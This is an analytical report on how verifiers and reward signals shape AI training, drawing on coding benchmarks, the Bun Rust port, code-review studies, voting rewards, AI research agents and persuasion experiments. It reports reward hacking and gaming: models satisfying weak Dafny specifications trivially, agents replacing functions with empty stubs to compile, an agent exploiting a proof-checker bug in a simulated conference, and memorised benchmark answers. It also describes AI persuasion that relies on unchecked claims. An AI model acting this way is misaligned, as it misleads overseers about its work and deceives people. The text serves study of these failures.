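In a master's thesis at MIT, Tan trained a model on feedback from Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each task described a function in words and gave a formal specification, and the model had to write the code. Tan trained the model, a version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights, on 618 tasks and kept 265 others for testing. The reward was 1 for verified code and 0.1 for code that compiled but failed verification. Everything else received 0, including answers that altered the specification or switched the verifier off.

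| Point in training | Average reward on training tasks | Average reward on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | not measured | 0.022 |
| Step 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Step 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

The two rewards diverged in the last 70 steps, a sign of overfitting. The earlier gain on unseen tasks looks impressive, and partial credit explains little of it. Even if every failed program at step 430 had earned 0.1, at least 53% of the programs would still have had to pass verification.

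But many specifications were too weak. In a task about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result be zero or more, so the model returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. The verifier correctly accepted both programs, because they met their specifications. Tan found these tricks in five tasks that the system logged at each test, so nobody knows how much of the gain they account for.

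Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger collection and kept the 1,149 that were faithful to their descriptions, not too revealing and not trivial. During training on these, the reward on unseen tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The training reward fell too, so overfitting was not the main cause. Removing the easy and exploitable tasks probably left too few tasks on which some attempts passed and others failed.

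In a third experiment, a model with 30 billion weights could try each task up to four times and read the verifier's error messages between attempts. It solved 5.4% of unseen tasks before training and 31.1% after. The 5.4% is a better baseline than the smaller model's 9.7%, which the thesis's summary uses, because the smaller model's run also differed in the number of attempts and the reward. The error messages seem to have helped less than intended, since 87 of the 90 successes in the logged tests came on the first attempt.

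These experiments bear on why AI has become so good at code. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* attributes this to the public record of programming, with 28 million public repositories and 500 million merged changes a year, not to well-structured problems. Python has both plentiful data and tests that are easy to run, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right. Dafny has a stricter checker and far less human code. Tan's models did learn from the checker, but a shortage of sound tasks soon limited them. The models were small and the runs short, so this only modestly supports the view that a verifier needs a lot of human work beforehand.

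### Two benchmarks with faulty tests

Weak specifications are also a problem outside obscure languages, and the tests in two of the most widely used coding benchmarks were faulty too. SWE-bench gives a model a report of a real software problem and the code from before the fix, then runs tests that the model cannot see. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, 500 of these tasks that experienced engineers had reviewed. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know why it had risen so little.

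OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

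The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that were hard for a strong model, so it is weak evidence about the other 362. Even so, it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time.

Some models passed faulty tasks anyway, apparently from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter it remembered from the software's later release notes, and the hidden tests required that parameter. Every leading model in the audit could reproduce some human fixes or task descriptions in detail.

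OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so these figures exclude any faults the filter missed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

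If the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 73%, so the 80.3% score must include passes on some of them. One likely reason is that some tests were too lenient. The engineers' most common complaint, affecting 9.4% of the benchmark, was that tests accepted incomplete fixes, while the AI agents reported this for only 4.1%. Another likely reason is that models copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' recorded history.

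The same faults matter when tests from real software are used to verify solutions in training, where lenient tests tend to do more lasting damage than strict ones. People wrote these tests for one particular change and never meant them to define every acceptable solution.

### A million lines and an existing test suite

Tests can support a very large coding job when they are thorough and do not depend on how the code works. The clearest case so far is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026, AI agents translated about 535,000 lines of Bun's code from Zig into Rust in 11 days. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, where programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

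*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the rewrite was done. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Up to 64 copies of Claude ran at once. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year for the same work.

The acceptance check was Bun's existing test suite, which was written in TypeScript and so could run unchanged on the new version. On Linux, the suite had about 60,000 tests containing 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the code after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. Before the merge, two other copies of Claude had looked for faults in each change without seeing the reasoning behind it. Sumner also read a lot of the code and tried the program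 by hand, but he did not rely on reading all million lines.

Compiling alone would have been a poor check, because when Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty ones. He stopped this by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

The tests missed some faults too. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke in it, and says his team has fixed them all. One came from an instruction that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig runs it in every version of the program, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive, so the fault did not appear in the developers' version. Another came from a placeholder left by an agent, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects reached.

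However, the new version fixed 128 bugs in the old one and ran 2% to 5% faster in Sumner's measurements. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) independently confirmed this by finding 563 Rust file names in the released program.

A port is an unusually favourable case. The old program already defined what the new one should do, and programmers had spent years writing tests for that behaviour. Someone building a new product has neither. The Bun port shows how much work AI can do when people have already built a good verifier.

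### More code than people can review

Most software teams rely on people as well as tests. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

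Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of the rise came from AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with that of coworkers in the same months, their preferred estimate was an increase of about 46%. Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61.

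The number of people reviewing grew by 1.5 times, while the number of changes grew by 3.1 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comments.

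The pattern is weaker at other companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI heavily than with how reviewers treat its code. Comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change.

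Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked output through to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone.

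| Measure of output | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for scarce human work. If the two have equal weight, an assumption made here only for illustration, the output of a stage is

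Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is what arrives from the stage before and H is human effort. When both are 1, Y is 1. Raising X to 2.8 raises Y only to 1.24, and no increase in X can take Y past 1.26 while H stays the same. Faster code generation then brings little further benefit until AI also takes over some of the reviewing and releasing.

### Maintainability, design and usefulness

Weaker human review has not yet produced an obvious fall in quality at the company that He and colleagues studied. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow their own AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures catch only faults that somebody notices quickly. He and colleagues point out that the measures miss maintainability, or how easily programmers can understand and change the code later.

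Suppose one program stores a tax rate in a single place and another repeats it in 40. Both give the same answers, so they pass the same tests and run at about the same speed. When the rate changes, a programmer has to edit one line in the first program but find and edit 40 in the second. Evidence on how AI affects code maintenance is mixed. One study cited by He and colleagues links AI-written code to growing maintenance problems, but in a controlled experiment they also cite, programmers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it.

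They also found that adopting AI raised output by about 44% in codebases started since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The newer codebases also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. If the state of the older code explains the difference, AI-written code that is hard to maintain could eventually reduce the gains from AI.

Tests are no better at judging design. The SWE-bench audit found tests that rejected sound solutions because a programmer had organised the code differently. Tests are even less able to measure usefulness, since a program may do exactly what its author intended without anyone wanting it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications rose in most of the four online stores they examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of them. They cannot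 tell whether the extra applications are poor or users are slow to find them, and their data leave out software that companies build for themselves.

Training on tests and timings rewards qualities such as maintainability only where a better design happens to pass more tests. A developer could score maintainability by having other agents make a series of later changes to each program and rewarding the version that still works after more of them. Each score would take many times as much computing, and somebody would still have to guess which changes users will want.

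## Domains without an automatic verifier

Programmers can at least test part of what they want from a program. No program can reliably score a short story, a business strategy, a new drug or a research plan. The reason differs in each case, and it determines how much money or time a developer would need to get a score.

| What is missing | Example | What a score would take |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed answer | Whether a story is well written, or whether a lie was justified | Deciding whose judgement counts |
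| An early answer | Whether a company's strategy works, or whether a drug is safe over decades | Years of waiting |
| A cheap answer | Whether a redesigned enzyme still works | A laboratory experiment for every attempt |
| A judge who is not an expert | Whether a research paper is any good | Hours or days of a specialist's time for every attempt |

Many tasks belong in several rows. A drug trial, for example, needs patients, years and specialists. Every task outside the top row has an answer that enough time or money will produce, so expert iteration would work in principle, but it would be extremely slow. If each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps had waited one day for a laboratory result, training would have taken 28 years.

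Waiting does not help in the top row, because readers who disagree about a story will probably still disagree next year. A model trained on their scores learns those readers' taste.

For most of these tasks, developers substitute a signal that a computer can produce quickly and that usually agrees with the judgement they want.

### Written criteria

A rubric reward is a score from a model that grades an answer against a written list of criteria. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about chest pain. A doctor might write a rubric that gives five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, two for asking how long the pain has lasted and one for avoiding jargon. It might subtract four for recommending a drug without asking what else the patient takes. An answer that recommends an ambulance in plain words but asks nothing earns six of the eight possible points, for a reward of 0.75.

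Each criterion is easier to judge than the whole answer. As with an answer key, the doctor writes the list only once, and a model can then use it to grade thousands of attempts. But a rubric, like a test suite, doesn't cover anything its author forgot to include.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how well a model can apply criteria to expert work, although the study did not use the grades for training. AI agents wrote papers on two open questions in AI. A separate copy of the model graded the drafts, seeing only the paper and the review form of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and human experts later rejected both papers too. The model also found many of the same faults as the experts. One expert complained that the personality traits under study seemed "hand-picked",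 a word the model's review also used.

But the model listed the faults that the experts considered most damaging alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. A rubric that adds up points can fail in the same way, because clear writing and a tidy bibliography can make up for a worthless experiment unless the weights are set well. Because both papers were bad, the test also cannot show whether the grader recognises good work or rejects everything.

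Another grader, an outside tool called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was more lenient. It recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Training would probably have made the problem worse, because a model trained on a lenient grader's scores learns to produce whatever the grader accepts.

### Models that grade proofs

Models are easier to train as graders when experts agree on the answer, as they usually do about whether a proof is valid. DeepSeek relied on this agreement for DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from November 2025 that writes proofs in ordinary language. The company trained a grader on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A grader rewarded only for the right score can correctly mark down a bad proof while citing faults that aren't there, so DeepSeek also trained a model to check whether the faults the grader listed were really in the proof.

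The grader then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. This model also graded its own proofs, and part of its reward depended on how accurate those grades were. It therefore earned more for admitting a gap than for hiding it, and the most for fixing the gap before submitting the proof. Using a large amount of computation per problem, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam.

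This is good evidence that a trained grader can stand in for Lean on competition problems. It is less certain that one can do so on harder problems, since the grader learned from proofs that experts could score, and a model that writes and grades with the same weights may miss the same gap both times. A verifier without an answer key may also miss more mistakes as the model it checks improves. The method is also of little use in subjects where experts give conflicting scores, because the grader has no consistent judgement to learn.

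Agents can also check one another. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. When the problems became too difficult, one agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Several agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. The researchers behind the simulation think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had. Genewein and colleagues add that agents given this power would have to resist collusion and persuasion by the agents they watch.

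### Agreement among a model's own answers

A model's answers can also be scored against each other, without any grader. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. The most common answer is right more often than a single answer, so it can stand in for an answer key.

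At first this worked well. On two of the three training sets, the model did about as well on new competition problems as a copy trained with the real answer key. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it reached about 75% of that copy's performance. At its best, it was about twice as accurate as the original model on all three. Part of this gain may not come from voting, since the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also improved on an older test when researchers gave it random scores.

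After 400 to 600 steps on DAPO, accuracy began to fall, then collapsed just as the reward shot up. The model had made its answers agree by writing an almost random string of text and then giving the same answer to nearly every problem. The same thing happened on the easier MATH problems when training ran for more than two passes through the data.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), a paper on the same kind of training, partly explains this by proving that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 100%, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, with the rest scattered. The wrong answer will usually win the vote, and each win makes it more common. If the two percentages were swapped, the same training would push the model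 towards always being right. Voting therefore improves a model on problems where its most common answer is already correct and makes it worse on the others.

Rewarding agreement works even less well for models without special training in mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. A general model about twice the size improved for a while on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps. Rewarding models for being certain of their answers led to collapse in every setting the paper tested.

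Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse:

- stopping training when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers, for which 1% of DAPO was enough;
- taking the votes from the original model, which stays fixed, and not from the model in training;
- training only on the easiest third of the problems, which the researchers could pick out by how strongly the model's answers agreed.

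With fixed votes, training was stable and reached about the same accuracy as the original method at its best point. But the votes don't change as the model trains, which limits what it can learn from them. At most, it learns to give in one try the answer that the original model would reach by voting over 32 tries, which is another case of "sharpening".

Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. It works for sums because correct answers match, but it is hard to apply to essays because two good ones on the same question may not share a single sentence. Voting therefore removes the need for an answer key mostly in subjects where people could have written one.

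### Predicting an answer that nobody can check

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the many problems that come with a good answer too long for a program to compare with a model's. For example, someone may have written a proof, but a program cannot tell whether a model's proof is equivalent to it. The paper's method, JEPO, avoids this comparison. The model writes out its reasoning about a problem, and the training procedure calculates how probable the human's answer would be if the model continued from there. Reasoning that makes the human answer more probable earns a higher score.

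If x is the problem, c a piece of reasoning and a* the human answer, the aim is to raise the probability π(a*|x), averaged over all the reasoning the model might write. A few samples do not give an unbiased estimate of how to change the weights to do this, so JEPO raises a lower limit on the logarithm of that probability:

log E_c[ π(a*|x, c) ] ≥ E_c[ log π(a*|x, c) ]

Here E_c is the average over the model's reasoning. Suppose the human answer has a probability of 0.5 after one piece of reasoning and 0.02 after another. The average probability is 0.26, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of √(0.5 × 0.02) = 0.1, so the lower bound is quite loose. Averaging the probabilities from several samples before taking the logarithm tightens the bound, and this version of JEPO trained better.

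JEPO also trains the model directly to predict the human answer from its own reasoning, which is ordinary imitation learning except that the model reasons first.

Tang and colleagues tested JEPO on Llama 3.1 models in three settings. On MATH, where a program can check every answer, JEPO did about as well as reinforcement learning with the checker. On Numina, a set of about 22,000 problems, at least 40% of the answers were in forms that a program could not score. For example, an answer might state that an inequality holds for every x, which can be written in many ways. JEPO improved faster than reinforcement learning on Numina and ended slightly ahead, especially on the problems the program could not score. A language model helped grade those results but was not used in training.

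In the last setting, all the answers were proofs. Models trained with JEPO assigned higher probability to human proofs of new problems than models trained by plain imitation did, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues did not grade proofs the models wrote, because even leading models had difficulty assessing long answers.

The proof result is therefore weak evidence that the models got better at proving things. In the Numina experiment, reinforcement learning made the model more accurate without making the human answers any more probable, since many correct answers are worded differently from the human one. Conversely, a model could become better at predicting how people write proofs while its own proofs stay flawed.

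JEPO also depends on a person having written a good answer. It gives the highest score to reasoning that leads to that answer, and a shorter or more original proof earns nothing extra. The model can develop its own reasoning, which it would not learn from simply imitating the answer. But because the target is always a human answer, JEPO makes better use of human data without offering an obvious way past the limits of that data.

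### Does skill carry over from checkable tasks?

Developers could avoid substitutes altogether if training on checkable tasks also improved a model at uncheckable ones. The Numina experiment provides a small but real example of such transfer, which Tang and colleagues mention as an aside. The reinforcement learning baseline received rewards only from problems that the program could score, yet it also improved on the test problems that the program could not.

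However, both groups of problems were mathematics from the same collection, and they differed mainly in the form of the final answer. Training on puzzles improved performance on school mathematics in ReSyn, and training on code improved performance on mathematics in Absolute Zero. These pairs of domains are less alike, but a program could check the answers in all of them. The results show that some reasoning skill is general, but not that it extends to work that needs taste or judgement.

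The evidence against transfer is also limited. R1-Zero was still poor at ordinary writing after millions of attempts at checkable problems, but long practice on mathematics may worsen a model's prose while improving its judgement about what to write. DeepSeek's results do not distinguish the effect on prose from the effect on judgement.

Little evidence exists partly because measuring skill at an uncheckable task requires experts, and the task is uncheckable because those experts are scarce. Kirgis and colleagues found enough experts for two research questions.

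### Open research questions

AI research is a useful test because one project contains tasks with and without an automatic verifier. Programs can check whether code runs and whether a new method beats an old one on a fixed test, but not whether the question was worth asking, whether the evidence settles it, or when to abandon an approach. Agents have already beaten human experts on tasks with a fixed score, such as making small language models train faster.

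Blind review of AI-written papers is a poor way to test research that can't be checked automatically. In two experiments, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked researchers who had worked on the original papers to grade the results. One question was about the structure and control of the personalities language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a particular kind of model's input data no longer resemble its training data. The agents could not look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same problem. Each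 agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model and a separate budget for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers, with human help only for a software bug and other practical matters. Of the eleven project collaborators who had predicted how the engineering would go, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

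The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents' early ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents tested each one on small or artificial data and dropped it when the result was negative. They started with their most ambitious idea and so ended up with their weakest. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but committed to a single method after five. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called the agent's conclusion that no useful signal existed "a huge leap" because it had tried only a few.

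When a model criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims until the paper was honest but uninteresting. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. The agents showed little sign of reward hacking and, if anything, gave up attractive claims too readily.

This pattern fits the idea that training on checkable tasks leaves gaps in judgement. In such tasks, a failed attempt usually means the approach was wrong, so it makes sense to try something else. In research, a negative result from a small experiment often means the experiment was too small. But the study cannot show that training caused the failures. Kirgis and colleagues also list poor awareness of time and ignored instructions, which might come from different weaknesses.

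Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had six days, much less than the original researchers took, although they didn't use all of it. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software produced nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model. Several stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

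They also point out that a verifier that reliably judged research could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. Their AI reviewers rejected the drafts for many of the right reasons, which suggests that such a verifier might be possible. Researchers would still need to test whether the same reviewers accept good papers.

### Persuasion

AI systems have surpassed experts at changing people's minds in writing, a skill that looks at least as hard to verify as research. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in rating with that of people who had chatted about something neutral.

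The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. The AI systems outperformed ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

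Hackenburg and colleagues used general-purpose models from four companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, without training them to persuade. They prompted the models to provide a lot of information, a strategy that had worked best in earlier experiments. So the models received feedback on persuasion only indirectly, through the researchers' choice of prompt. The models had presumably learned from human ratings during post-training, as chatbots generally do, but we can't tell from the experiments how much that contributed.

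The advantage came largely from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of about 37, and its advantage over the debaters disappeared. By then, 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but their results improved by only one point, which could be chance.

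The tie doesn't prove equal skill, because a model held to short replies by a prompt may do worse than one that had practised them. Still, it suggests that at equal length the models were about as persuasive as the best people available, which is roughly where imitation would be expected to leave them. They then exceeded human performance by writing faster, without needing any argument that a debater could not have made. When volume counts, the human-data ceiling limits the quality of each sentence but not the result of the conversation. In research, writing faster did not help the agents, which finished early with the wrong plan.

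Persuasion can also be scored with a survey that measures whether an argument changed someone's mind a few minutes later, even though people disagree about what makes an argument good. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, or about £2.80 for a typical 14-minute conversation. At that rate, 5.3 million conversations, one for each answer R1-Zero wrote in training, would cost about £15 million. One person's change of mind is a noisy score, but a large company could afford the experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues published only a few example transcripts, partly because the rest, with their scores attached, could help someone train a model to persuade.

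Such a score would reward the wrong thing in at least two ways. The number of claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Training a model on changes of opinion would therefore do little to make it accurate. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A score taken after 14 minutes measures a brief change of opinion, so a campaign that wants a lasting change would have to measure it later.

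### The speed of the physical world

Some answers come late because they depend on real-world processes that take time. Genewein and colleagues include this delay in a broader argument about a limit they call the abstraction barrier. The hypothesis, from group member Alexander Lerchner, is that a system trained mainly on human writing may be unable to go beyond the concepts in it. People developed concepts such as force over many generations by observing the world, proposing explanations and testing them, whereas a language model receives these concepts ready-made. On this view, rapid progress on benchmarks shows how quickly models master what people already know and can check, and does not predict equally rapid progress beyond it.

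Lerchner argues that symbols mean something only because an agent that experiences the world connects them to it, so computation alone cannot discover a basic new concept. This is a philosophical claim with little evidence for it. The mathematical proofs of November 2026 may count against it if specialists confirm that they share a new framework, but mathematicians can check a concept without doing experiments.

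The practical part of the argument holds even if Lerchner is wrong about computation. A system might propose a new law of physics or a new biological mechanism in seconds, but somebody still has to find out whether it is true. Chemical reactions take time, machines can move heavy objects only so fast, and nobody can precisely simulate a new organism or the weather for long. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck. Where it applies, AI would improve at the pace of experimental science rather than computing. They think large groups of AI systems might still achieve far more than people do, even if no single system got past the bottleneck.

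One reply is that developers can simulate the world. With a good simulator, a system can collect experience as fast as its computers run. Google DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, for example, learned from a very large number of simulated tasks generated by a program. Genewein and colleagues expect AI to help write more simulators.

A simulator works as a verifier only where its rules are right, and its rules come from what people already know. A simulator of falling objects written before Galileo would probably have made heavy objects fall faster, and a system trained on it would have learned the same error. Simulation is therefore most useful when scientists know the basic rules but can't work out the consequences by hand, and least useful for finding out that the rules are wrong.

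Laboratories can also run many experiments at once. If testing a catalyst takes a day, a laboratory with 1,000 reactors can test 1,000 candidates in a day, while a single reactor would need almost three years. But experiments often depend on earlier results. Suppose a discovery takes 20 rounds, each with four weeks of thinking and one week in the laboratory, for a total of 100 weeks. An AI system that did all the thinking instantly would cut this to 20 weeks. It could not shorten the rounds further by being more intelligent, but it could reduce their number by choosing better experiments and running more of them in parallel. With five rounds, the discovery would take five weeks.

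A drug's effects after ten years take ten years to observe, no matter how many experiments run in parallel. Medical researchers often avoid the wait by measuring something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure instead of heart attacks. That gives an AI system a score within weeks, but a system trained on that score would look for drugs that lower blood pressure, including any that don't prevent heart attacks.

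## Does cheap verification prevent the slowdown?

In mathematics, where checks are reliable and take little effort, AI systems have proved theorems that the best human experts had failed to prove. If the catch-up slowdown comes, it will probably come from work without such checks, and forecasters disagree about how much AI progress depends on that work. They differ mainly on how much valuable work a computer can check and whether skill at that work carries over to the rest. Less attention has gone to whether checking will take more effort as AI systems improve.

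### The forecasts

Silver and Sutton see the least reason for a lasting slowdown. They expect experience, meaning the results of a system's own actions, to replace human data as the main source of improvement. The score can come from a person instead of a program that checks answers in seconds. In their cake example, it comes from the person who eats the cake. They would therefore count as checkable a lot of work that no test suite covers.

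Forethought forecasts a fairly minor slowdown in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the number of chips hardly changes. Besides the human-data ceiling, the essay describes a second problem, the "paradigm tax", which arises because people have written nothing about the techniques that AI invents. Today's models depend on such writing because they learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person takes in. A system that had reached human level at AI research could therefore drop below it again after replacing the Transformer, the design inside most language models. It could recover by generating a large and varied set of examples, which would take some time and computing. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

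Its conclusions are less certain for the period before the explosion. If skills learned through reinforcement learning carry over poorly, developers may have to build training data for most of the tasks in AI research, which could significantly delay its automation.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that AI companies lack the data to let them practise most things. Code is unusual because the written record of programming is the work itself, whereas records of most other work only describe it. Reed compares training on such descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Simulations cannot supply some of the missing data, because it depends on choices that customers, voters or opponents have not yet made. A company that improved its models only against its own benchmarks would raise their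 scores but improve little else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible, but only after AI systems have worked throughout the economy for a long time.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, reaches a similar view from what the companies buy. They pay for environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet. A system that learned on the job as people do would not need these. In one of his examples, an AI researcher tells a biologist that a model could easily learn to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. Patel replies that nobody would profit from building a training program for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. He thinks human-level learning on the job may take another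 five to ten years. His inference from the purchases is not very strong, since a company that expected such a system in three years would still want to sell a model that can use a spreadsheet today.

In *A Stargate for Data*, Depue also thinks data now limit progress in each field. But he expects pre-training and reinforcement learning to be enough to automate most knowledge work once somebody has collected the data.

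Nathan Lambert, who worked on *Tulu 3*, wrote in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) that language models showed no sign of following AlphaGo, which became far stronger than any person in one narrow domain. He argued that AlphaGo only had to play Go, while AI research and software engineering are not closed systems with simple checks. He expected models to become reliable at many things, not superhuman at a few. That prediction has held up poorly in mathematics. A model that writes proofs for Lean works in something close to a closed system, and the Riemann proof of November 2026 goes beyond anything people had established, even though an expert steered it. His claim about AI research has held up better, since human experts rejected both papers that AI agents wrote on open-ended questions in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

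### Is the handicap equal at every step?

Forethought expects progress to keep accelerating mainly because the lack of human data makes every step harder by about the same amount. In its example, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. Having to make its own data might stretch these steps to 6 and 1.5 months. Each step takes 50% longer, but the second is still a quarter as long as the first.

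The conclusion follows only if the 50% stays at 50%. Let *t* be the length of the first step without the handicap, and *q* the length of each step divided by the length of the one before. Let *h* be the handicap on the first step (1.5 in the example) and *c* the factor by which the handicap grows from one step to the next. Step *n* then takes

t·h·(q·c)^(n−1)

Progress accelerates as long as *q·c* is less than 1. Forethought's argument is the case where *c* equals 1, meaning the handicap stays constant. In its example *q* is 1/4, so the handicap would have to quadruple between steps to cancel the acceleration. If *q* is 0.8, so that each step would otherwise be a fifth shorter than the last, a 25% increase between steps is enough. The table assumes a first step of four months without the handicap.

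| Handicap | Length of steps 1 to 5, in months | Total, in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0, 3.2, 2.6, 2.0, 1.6 | 13.4 |
| 1.5 at every step | 6.0, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1, 2.5 | 20.2 |
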